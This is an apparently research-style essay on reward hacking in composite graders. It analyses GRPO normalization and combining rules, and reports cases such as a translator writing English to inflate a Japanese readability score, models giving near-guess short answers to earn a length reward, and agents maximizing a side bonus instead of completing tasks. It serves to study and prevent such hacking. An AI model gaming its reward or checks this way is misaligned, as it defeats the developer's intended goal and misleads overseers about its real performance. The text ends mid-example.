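# Does optimization exploit the weakest module of a composite grader?

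## Composite graders and what "weakest" can mean

A composite grader combines the outputs of several checks, called modules, into one reward or verdict. A module might be an object detector, a test suite or a language model acting as judge. Developers use composite graders to train and test AI systems whose work has to meet several requirements at once. For example, a program should pass its tests and also run quickly, and a picture should contain what the customer ordered and also look good. Some modules are better than others, which raises the suspicion that a system in training will learn to exploit the weakest one. This is hard to test because "weakest" can mean at least three different things.

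### An image generator and its grader

Suppose a developer wants an image generator to handle requests such as "three loaves on a shelf under a sign that reads BREAD". An object detector, a neural network that finds and labels things in a picture, counts the loaves. Optical character recognition (OCR) software transcribes the sign. A preference model, trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures, predicts how much people would like the result.

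Such modules can be very simple. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained an image model on each of the three in separate runs. Their score for counting is

$$1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}$$

so two loaves in place of three earn 0.67. For text, they count the letters one would have to change, add or delete to repair the sign, divide by the length of the target and subtract the result from 1, with a floor at zero. "BREAP" earns 0.8. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) describes a real grader much like the one in the example. Its image model, UniAR, trained on the plain average of two picture-quality models, an OCR reader and a detector. Developers have reason to combine: human raters in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) found that training on a preference model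 cost image quality, and that training for OCR cost aesthetics.

The generator, or policy, is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The reward is the number the grader gives each output, and training changes the policy to increase it. A verifier is a module that accepts or rejects an output by checking it against something definite, such as a known answer or a set of tests. The loaf counter and the text reader are close to verifiers, but the preference model has no fact to check outputs against.

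Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the intended goal. For pass/fail rewards, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, define a hack as a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The average reward is then the share of correct responses plus the share of hacks, and training raises this sum regardless of the split. If 40 pictures in 100 are right and 10 are hacks, the reward is 0.5. If later 30 are right and 50 are hacks, the reward has risen to 0.8 although the generator has become worse. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. They proved that, over the full set of policies that choose at random among their options, no pair of rewards meets this standard unless one of them is constant. In theory, then,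 nearly every grader is hackable, and the interesting question is which hacks training actually reaches.

The flaws that optimization can exploit are often mundane. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) explains that the released version of the *Flow-GRPO* text score counts zero errors whenever the target string appears anywhere in the transcription. If the target were "BREAD", a sign reading "BREADBREADQX" would earn full marks.

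### Four combining rules

The combining rule turns module scores into one score. Write $s_D$, $s_T$ and $s_P$ for the scores of the detector, the text reader and the preference model, each between 0 and 1. The commonest rule is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_D s_D + w_T s_T + w_P s_P$$

Some weights can be negative. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) starts from a reward for the right medical answer and subtracts penalties for skipping the reasoning or putting it in the wrong place. The most important property of a weighted sum is that a high score on one module can make up for a low score on another. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to fine-tuning tools that the company is now retiring, gives an example that averages a name check and an email address check, so an output with the wrong address can still score up to 0.5. With equal weights, a beautiful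 picture of a perfect BREAD sign scores 0.67 even if it contains no bread.

A gate pays nothing unless the output passes a given module. With the detector as gate and $\tau$ as the pass mark,

$$R = \begin{cases} w_T s_T + w_P s_P & \text{if } s_D \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the breadless picture earns zero. *H²R* (2026), a method for training on mathematics, uses a gate of this sort: a correct answer earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for good intermediate steps, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Removing the gate cut accuracy from 45.65% to 39.13%, and 34.2% of wrong answers then collected a high score for their steps. Multiplying scores has a similar effect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplication is the same thing as a gate when the main score is pass/fail, and acts as a soft gate when the score is continuous. A gate has its own cost,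 though, since it raises the stakes on one module. Any picture that gets past a faulty detector can collect everything behind it.

An agreement check gives reward only when modules that examine the same thing agree. The developer could add a second text reader and reward the sign only if both readers transcribe it as BREAD. This catches mistakes that only one reader makes but misses mistakes that both make.

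Learned fusion replaces the fixed formula with a small model fitted to examples with known good scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), the fitted models learned how much weight to give each judge and how to correct its scale. When the experimenters distorted the judges' scores, these models remained fairly stable, while the fit of a plain average dropped by up to 40%. The distortions were fixed in advance, which makes this a milder test than a policy that keeps adapting to whatever the fusion rewards would pose.

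### How GRPO turns scores into training

Many of the training runs that bear on the question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the output's advantage. An update then makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a stronger push the further the advantage is from zero. The updated policy produces the next group.

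In an example with four pictures, one has a sign with a single wrong letter and gets a text score of 0.8, while the other three have signs with three wrong letters each and get 0.4 each.

| Picture | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.5) | Advantage (divided by 0.173) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.58 |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation vary. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by three instead of four would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. Programmers also add a tiny constant to the denominator, because the standard deviation is zero when all four rewards are equal. In that case, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

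Two features of this arithmetic matter for exploitation. First, the advantages depend only on relative differences between scores, so they would be exactly the same if picture A had earned 0.53 and the rest 0.49. Second, a lone success gets a larger advantage in a larger group. One high score among otherwise equal scores has an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$ in a group of $n$, which is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of sixteen, the size UniAR used. This holds whether the high score comes from a lucky exploit or a lucky good picture. When several modules feed the reward, a module whose scores vary widely within the group also affects the advantage more than its weight suggests.

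The usual restraint on the policy is a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues found that without this penalty, training on the preference model made the pictures look alike.

### Three meanings of "weakest"

The "weakest" module can mean the one that is least accurate on ordinary outputs. To identify it, the developer collects pictures from the generator before training, has people label them, and counts each module's mistakes.

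The weakest module can also be the one that is easiest to fool, meaning that it takes the least effort or change to raise its score without doing what the module is meant to check. For a policy in training, a natural measure of this difficulty is how many pictures it has to generate before one scores higher than it deserves. The difficulty depends on both the module and the policy, so it may differ for another generator, or for the same one a thousand steps later.

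"Weakest" can also mean most influential, where a module's influence is the change in the final score per unit of change in the module's own score. In a weighted sum, a module's influence is its weight. If the final score is the minimum of the module scores, only the lowest-scoring module has any influence.

With invented numbers, each meaning picks out a different module:

| Module | Wrong on ordinary pictures | Pictures that earn undeserved full marks | Weight in the sum |
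|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 10% | **1 in 40** | 0.3 |
| OCR reader | 4% | 1 in 4,000 | **0.5** |
| Preference model | **30%** | 1 in 900 | 0.2 |

The preference model is the least accurate, the detector is the easiest to fool (perhaps it counts brown smudges as loaves), and the OCR reader has the most influence.

Training would probably exploit the detector most, at least early on. UniAR drew 16 pictures for each of 32 prompts at every step, 512 in all. At that rate, about 13 pictures per step would fool the detector, while one would fool the preference model roughly every second step and one would fool the OCR reader every eighth step. But UniAR trained for 600 steps, enough for about 77 undeserved full marks from the OCR reader even if the policy never learned anything from them, and the OCR reader's marks carry the largest weight. Once every picture has its smudges, the detector's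 score also no longer separates the pictures within a group, so any remaining gradient must come from the other modules. The most exploited module could therefore change during a run.

Accuracy is probably the worst guide of the three, although it is the easiest to measure. Many errors are harmless to the developer. A detector that misses real loaves gives the policy nothing to exploit, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trained one policy against several deliberately degraded verifiers, attributes the hacking to optimism, meaning over-generous marks for behaviour that the policy can reach. Standard accuracy tests also use outputs that did not come from a search for the module's flaws. *No Free Checker*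 (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, concludes that such tests overstate a verifier's value to a policy that trains on it.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for solving mathematics problems and, with equal weight, for answering in under 200 tokens (word fragments). A small Qwen model ended up giving nine-token answers that were little more than guesses. The share of problems it solved within four tries was 0.138, against 0.481 for the same model trained on correctness alone. *Multi-Reward Hacking* also proves a result for a simplified setting with two pass/fail rewards. If the combining rule treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning only one, an idealized GRPO moves towards the behaviour that earns the easier reward, wherever the policy starts. In the experiment, the length counter measured the answers correctly, and the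 fault lay in the combining rule, which rewarded shortness by itself. A search for the weakest module can therefore blame one that works perfectly.

### The question in testable form

In a fair test, the developer ranks the modules separately by accuracy, difficulty of exploitation and influence, then trains the policy on the composite score. At intervals, each module scores a sample of outputs, and people independently measure what that module is meant to check, for example by counting the loaves and reading the signs. The exploited module is the one whose score diverges most from its independent measure, and the developer can see which ranking had put it first. For a stronger test, the developer repairs that module, trains again and sees where the gap reappears.

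The independent measure is necessary. Moya and colleagues proved that the full record of a training run, including every output, verdict and gradient, is not enough to determine whether hacks exist, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Researchers therefore use a held-out grader, which is kept out of training and used only to check whether reward gains are real.

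There are three rival predictions. If pressure goes to one weak module, a single gap should grow while the others stay roughly flat. If pressure spreads over all the modules, every gap should grow, perhaps at different speeds. The third possibility is a shared blind spot, a fault in the output that no module detects. In the running example, the generator might draw the same shelf from the same angle every time. The loaf count would be right, the sign legible and the picture pleasant, and because each module scores one picture at a time, none would detect the repetition. All the module-level gaps would stay near zero, while a held-out grader that compares pictures would give the generator a lower score.

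For modules that judge the same quality, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a shared fault matters. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Averaging three judges with unrelated errors cuts the variance to a third. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to two thirds, and with identical errors it doesn't fall at all. Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal a shared error, because an error common to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) observed something like this during training in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They rewarded a policy with the average verdict of four language models, and after an early improvement its accuracy on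 school mathematics fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had found stock phrasings that most of the four endorsed. It is uncertain how far this carries over to specialist modules. A loaf counter and a text reader are less likely to err together than two language models, but they also check less of the picture.

### Deliberate attackers and trained policies

Some of the best evidence on combined checks comes from security research, where a person tries to fool the system. The attacker can choose which module to target and can often see its gradients, which show how to alter each pixel to raise the score. Attackers can therefore produce images that no generator would ever produce by chance. They can also compare how hard each module is to fool before they start, and research on combined face-and-fingerprint checks models this difficulty explicitly.

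A policy in training has no such plan. GRPO updates it using only scores for outputs it has already produced, not a gradient of the grader. Wahi distinguishes what a policy could represent from what its search will find: a language model gives some probability to every possible text, but a run that draws a million samples is very unlikely to sample an exploit with a probability of one in a trillion. The optimizer can exploit a flaw without any understanding of it, simply by reinforcing whatever scores well.

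A successful attack therefore proves that an exploit exists, but it is little evidence of whether training would find it. A failed attack is more informative, provided the attacker had full access and could change the input freely. Many attackers cannot, because they must keep the change invisible or fit it on a printed sticker, whereas a policy can redraw the whole picture.

Another advantage policies have over attackers is repetition. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small model with a deliberately flawed grader that rewarded correct answers but also any answer below zero. Over training, the share of negative answers rose from 0.7% to 99.9%, and the share of problems the model solved within four tries fell to 2.6%. An attacker might have spotted the flaw in a minute by reading the grader's code, but the policy could learn to exploit it just by occasionally giving a negative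 answer and being rewarded.

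## A translator rewarded for accuracy and readability

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using a grader with two modules. The accuracy module was BLEURT, a neural network that estimates how well a translation matches the meaning of a reference translation. The readability module was jReadability, a formula that estimates how easy a Japanese text is for learners. The reward was the plain sum of the two scores.

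They trained three models of about three billion parameters each. As an independent measure, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training and picked the better one, weighing accuracy and readability together. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of the time. Two of the models gave these results, with MO-GRPO being the remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose:

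| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None (base) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None (base) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

With GRPO, Llama's readability score rose by a third while its translations got worse, because the model learned to write English instead of Japanese. In one example, the source text described how technology had changed people's lives over a decade, with many working from home. The GRPO model returned a simpler English sentence, ending "our lives have changed a lot because of technology", and left out working from home. This earned 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model wrote a slightly garbled Japanese sentence that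 earned 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. The reward therefore favoured the English sentence, with a total of 1.56 against 1.09.

The formula explains the 0.99. PyPI's *jreadability* page, which documents the software that Ichihara and colleagues used, gives it as

$$11.724 - 0.056L - 0.126K - 0.042W - 0.145V - 0.044P$$

where $L$ is the mean number of words per sentence and $K$, $W$, $V$ and $P$ are the percentages of Chinese-derived words, native Japanese words, verbs and particles. Every term after the first subtracts points. The easiest level of real Japanese scores between 5.5 and 6.5. If the software finds no Japanese words in a 14-word English sentence, only the length term applies, and the score is about 10.9. (The scores in the table lie between 0 and 1, so Ichihara and colleagues must have rescaled them.)

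The formula works well on actual Japanese. Lee and Hasebe, in *Readability measurement of Japanese texts based on levelled corpora*, fitted it to textbook passages and parliamentary transcripts that they had sorted into six levels, and it explained about 90% of the variation in level. They then confirmed its reliability on reading passages from 25 years of a Japanese proficiency test. These checks included no text in other languages, which a translator can easily produce during training.

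The exploit was also partly due to BLEURT, which scored the English sentence only 0.12 below the Japanese one, although an English sentence is useless as a Japanese translation. If the accuracy module had penalized the English sentence more heavily, the exploit would not have increased the total reward.

### Why the sum favoured readability

GRPO computes its advantages from the total reward, and a total mostly follows whichever part varies most. Write $R = R_1 + \dots + R_K$ for the sum of $K$ rewards, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage is then $A = (R - \mu)/\sigma$. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $R_i$, the covariance of that reward with the advantage is

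$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma}, \qquad X_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

This is the central theorem of *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are independent, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, which is proportional to the reward's standard deviation.

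If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 25} \approx 5.10$. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is $1/5.10 \approx 0.20$, and the second's is $5/5.10 \approx 0.98$. An output that does well on the first reward and slightly badly on the second will usually get a negative advantage.

MO-GRPO computes a separate advantage for each reward and adds the results. Each part has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of two independent parts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and each part's correlation with the sum is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Multiplying one of the rewards by ten no longer changes the sum.

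The problem comes from adding the rewards first, not from dividing the total by its standard deviation. The division rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor, which can't change a correlation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, therefore has the same weakness, and the Llama model trained with it also lost to the base model, with a win rate of 42.6%. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one large-scale reward accounts for 91.1% of the variance of the total. Its remedy changes the denominator but keeps the summed reward in the numerator, so by the same reasoning it can change how much different groups count, but not which reward dominates within a group.

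In the Japanese data, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of its BLEURT scores, depending on the type of text. These standard deviations are across different source texts, but readability also varied more than BLEURT throughout Sarashina's GRPO training. If the ratio were three to one and the two rewards were independent, readability would have a correlation of 0.95 with the advantage, and BLEURT would have a correlation of 0.32.

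A correlation of 0.32 should still have improved accuracy slowly, but accuracy fell, probably because of the covariance term. Ichihara and colleagues tracked the two scores during an MO-GRPO run and found a negative correlation between them, presumably because simpler wording loses some of the meaning. If that correlation were −0.4, for illustration, and the spreads were three to one, the theorem would give 0.94 for readability and −0.07 for accuracy, so updates would push slightly against accuracy. For two rewards, this reversal happens whenever their correlation is below minus the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Normalizing the rewards separately prevents it, because both correlations become $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards. With $\rho = -0.4$, each is 0.55.

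Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance and used these fixed values to put the rewards on a common scale. This also prevented the hacking, so comparable scales seem to matter most. In the second, they varied the number of translations per group. The imbalance grew worse with larger groups. As the group grew from two to six, GRPO's readability score for Sarashina rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

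### Was readability the weakest module?

Readability was the most influential module, if influence depends on how much a score varies as well as its weight. Nothing suggests that it was the least accurate on ordinary translations. It was easy to exploit, though the degree depended on the policy. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, gained readability under GRPO without losing any BLEURT, while Llama3-8B lost a little BLEURT.

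The Japanese experiment can't separate the effects of high variance and an easy exploit, because both were present. An experiment on translation into Chinese comes closer to separating them. Its readability module, TRank, had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 on most types of text, compared with less than 0.1 for BLEURT. Even before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs weren't in Chinese, so the exploit was available from the first step. GRPO raised this share to 68.7%, and the win rate fell to 33.2%.

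Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the module. They ran a language detector on each output and gave any text that wasn't Chinese a very bad readability score.

| Training | Not Chinese, original module | Win rate | Not Chinese, repaired module | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The repair helped about as much as the new algorithm. It can't have worked by reducing the variance of the readability score, because such a large penalty increases the variance, at least until the policy learns to avoid the penalty. Ichihara and colleagues note that GRPO still concentrated on TRank, but now the policy could raise that score only by writing simpler Chinese. Variance thus seems to determine which module GRPO concentrates on, and whether this does harm seems to depend on that module's flaws.

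Sarashina's result with GRPO fits this reading. Its BLEURT score fell from 0.66 to 0.62, much like Llama's, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the base model's 66.0% of the time. The smaller Qwen model was also preferred to the base model, but only 53.0% of the time. Sarashina specializes in Japanese, and it may have kept writing Japanese and made real gains in readability while losing a little accuracy. MO-GRPO balanced the two better, but a lopsided gain is not necessarily a hack. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because Ichihara and colleagues had no human judges and GPT-4o-mini might overrate simple prose.

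### When one reward is easier to earn

Optimization can concentrate on one reward even when the rewards are on the same scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems, giving one point for the right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. A model can learn to write less much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

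The obvious remedy is to give length a smaller weight. They tried four weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight of correctness at 1. They also tested a conditional length reward, which pays for a short answer only if the answer is correct. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, GRPO produced these results:

| Length weight | Accuracy, ordinary length reward | Over the limit | Accuracy, conditional length reward | Over the limit |
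|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 56.5% | 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 56.8% | 51.2% |

Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the problems and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. Halving the length weight had almost no effect on length, and even at a quarter of the weight only 4.9% of answers were too long. Accuracy rose by three points as the weight fell, but with the ordinary length reward it stayed below its starting level at every weight. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximizes a much easier reward regardless of the weights, which is slightly too strong given the three-point rise.

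An example with invented numbers shows why small changes in weight can have so little effect. Suppose that on one problem the model's short answers are right 20% of the time and its long ones 60%. With a length weight of $w$, short answers earn $0.2 + w$ on average and long ones earn 0.6. Training favours short answers whenever $w$ is more than 0.4, so weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 all favour short answers, and only 0.25 favours long ones.

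With the conditional reward, short answers earn $0.2(1 + w)$, which is at most 0.4, so long answers now earn more at every weight in the experiment. Once the model learns to get short answers right more than 30% of the time, short answers earn more at a weight of 1.

The conditional reward, which is a gate, raised GRPO's accuracy by about three points at equal weights, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the gate in place, lowering the weight had a steady effect on length, so the developer regained some control over the balance between accuracy and length.

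Liu and colleagues' algorithm, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, like MO-GRPO, and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. It reached 53.1% on AIME with the ordinary length reward at full weight, still below the untrained model. With the conditional reward, it reached 57.7%, and only 12.3% of answers were too long. Separate normalization helped, but AIME accuracy rose above the untrained model's only with the conditional reward.

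The length counter made no errors in any of these runs, so the fault was in the combining rule, as it was with the nine-token answers in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the hard reward first in another way. It trains models to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The paper points out that summing rewards can punish a correct proof. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, with an extra point for being short. In a group of four, two short correct proofs earn 2 each, a long correct proof earns 1, and a short incorrect proof earns 0. The mean is 1.25, so the long correct proof gets a negative advantage. In GDEPO, when few proofs in a group are correct, Lean's verdict alone decides whether an advantage is positive or negative, and the other rewards only change its size.

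Gates can also leave a policy with little reward. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared adding and multiplying two rewards, one for the right answer and one for the right format, in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B used the right format 77.5% of the time after training on the sum, but only 38.0% after training on the product, almost the same as before training. It answered fewer than a third of these questions correctly, so the product rarely rewarded good formatting. But with another small model, the product worked better than the sum on the same questions.

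### Rewards with little left to gain

An easy reward soon approaches its maximum. In a plain sum, it then loses influence automatically, because the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls from 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.14 at 98%. Separate normalization has the unwelcome effect of restoring that influence. If one answer in a group of 16 is too long, its length advantage is −3.87, even if overlong answers have become very rare.

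Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, correct for this by shrinking the weight of a reward as it nears its maximum. They normalize each reward separately and then multiply its weight by

$$(1 - s)^{\gamma}$$

where $s$ is the average score in the current batch, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If length averages 0.98 and correctness 0.40, with $\gamma = 0.75$, the length weight shrinks to 0.05 of its original value and the correctness weight to 0.68. Correctness then counts about 13 times as much as length.

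They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, again with rewards for correctness and brevity. With the correction, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 49.9%, against 42.6% for GDPO and 47.8% before training. Answers averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO and 2,212 before training. GRPO scored 33.2%, but that run also had a format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, so it isn't a fair comparison. Although average accuracy rose with the correction, accuracy on AIME problems fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

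Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) question separate normalization itself in *DVAO*. They trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correctness and length. GDPO kept 99.99% of answers within the length limit, but its accuracy was 14.7%, less than half the untrained model's 33.3%. Using the plain sum of the rewards gave 46.3% accuracy, with 98.7% of answers within the limit. Normalizing each reward without GDPO's final rescaling gave 45.4% accuracy, so the rescaling probably contributed to the collapse as well.

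Their own method, DVAO, appears to do the opposite of MO-GRPO, since it multiplies each normalized advantage by the standard deviation of its reward, which cancels the earlier division. Within any one group, DVAO's advantages are therefore those of the plain sum times a constant, which is smaller when the rewards conflict. DVAO's accuracy was 47.5%, and 99.9% of its answers were within the limit.

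The theorem can accommodate both these results and those in *MO-GRPO*, although they seem to conflict. Before training, Qwen3-8B stayed within the length limit 94% of the time, so the length reward had a standard deviation of about 0.23. Correctness, at 33%, had one of about 0.47. The plain sum therefore favored correctness, which the developers cared about most. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the untrained model had an average length score of only 0.42, which left much more room for length to dominate. DVAO reached 40.0% in that comparison, slightly below GDPO.

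A reward component's influence depends on how much it varies within each group at the time of the update, which can differ greatly from how much it varies over a whole run. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave language-model agents 10 points for completing a household task in a text-based simulation, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 per attempt for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, they all received the same task reward, and the bonus supplied most of the remaining variation. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation then turned small differences in the bonus into full-sized advantages. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

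Lowering the weight of the bonus to a tenth didn't help, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Removing the division brought success back to the level of ordinary training. But this doesn't always work. When Liu and colleagues removed the division in an experiment on calling software tools, the model never learned the required format, although with ordinary GRPO it used the format 76% of the time.

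Wang also found that variation wasn't enough to cause a collapse. Every signal that led to a collapse kept varying within groups and could also be gamed. This matches what happened when Ichihara and colleagues repaired their Chinese readability module.

### What normalization cannot repair

Separate normalization gives the modules roughly equal influence, which is useful if they are equally important and trustworthy. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that it can cause problems when the modules aren't, and suggest adding weights for importance or confidence. To set those weights, the developer has to know which module is unreliable, and can't tell that from the variance of its scores. In one of the paper's simulations, the three rewards had the same underlying value plus different amounts of random noise, so the reward with the highest variance was also the least reliable. But in the translation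 experiments, most of the variation in readability scores presumably reflected real differences between texts.

Normalization can also magnify noise. If all the outputs in a group are equally good and a module's scores differ only by chance, dividing by the small standard deviation makes these random differences look important. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the right update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

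MO-GRPO also cannot resolve a real conflict between two goals. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen to follow instructions using a preference model that favours long answers and a length score that rewards matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44, almost the same as before training. They consider this the right outcome when both goals matter, but the training accomplished very little.

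A faulty module can do damage under any of these weighting schemes. Wang and colleagues set a fraction of the length scores to zero regardless of how long the answers were. With 10% of the scores corrupted, the effect on correctness was negligible. With 30%, correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points under GDPO and by 10.2 under DVAO, nearly all that DVAO's training had gained. Their own method lost 2.1 points at its stronger setting. Each of these figures comes from a single run. The false zeros lower the average length score, so a nearly mastered reward appears to have room for improvement and the weighting rules give it more weight.

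## Image generators scored by detectors, text readers and preference models

Researchers can train the same image generator on each module separately and then on a combination, which makes it easier to see which module has the most influence. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* with the image generator Janus-Pro, which has one- and seven-billion-parameter versions.

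The composite reward has three modules. HPS is a preference model that scores a picture's visual appeal and its fit to the prompt. Grounding DINO is an object detector. In the version of its reward that *IRIS* (2025) describes, each requested object earns 1 if the detector finds it and 0 if it doesn't. ORM is a language model that also processes images, and its score is the probability that it answers "Yes" to whether the picture matches the entire prompt.

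### What each training run gained and lost

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Training on HPS raised HPS and a separate aesthetic score, but lowered the scores for drawing the right objects and matching the prompt. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score from that grader but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and the score from a picture-quality model. In these runs, the pictures became simple scenes built around one object.

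The combined run on HPS and the detector made steadier, more moderate gains. But Hong and colleagues report that it stayed biased towards HPS, and its pictures still looked oversaturated.

GPT-4o also scored the trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, a model prompted for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should draw mooncakes. Consistency is how well the image fits the prompt.

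| Training reward | Consistency (1B) | Realism (1B) | Aesthetics (1B) | Consistency (7B) | Realism (7B) | Aesthetics (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

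The bias towards HPS shows in the small model's aesthetics score, which was almost as high in the combined run as with HPS alone and far higher than with the detector alone. Combining the rewards still helped the larger model, as HPS alone reduced its consistency and realism while HPS plus the detector improved all three scores. The small model improved on every GPT-4o score with every reward.

### Was HPS weaker, or just finer-grained?

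Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to test the modules directly. Each pair shared a prompt, but people had judged one picture to be free of artifacts and the other to contain some, such as a distorted object. A module got full credit for scoring the clean picture higher and half credit for a tie.

| Module | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy | Correct when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
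| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 | 74% |

The three accuracies are similar, but they result from very different behaviour. HPS always scored one image higher than the other, but on these pairs its choices were close to random. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 108 to 94 about a third of the time. The detector usually tied the two images, but when it scored one higher, it was right almost four times out of five.

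Tied detector scores matter because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. In one published pair of pictures of a wooden table and a fabric hat, the detector scored both 1.0, while HPS scored the clean one 0.2878 and the flawed one 0.2893. If the group contained only these two pictures, that 0.0015 difference would give the flawed one an advantage of +1 and the clean one −1.

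An example with four pictures and invented scores shows how influence can shift between the modules. In the first group, all four pictures contain both requested objects. In the second, picture D lacks one.

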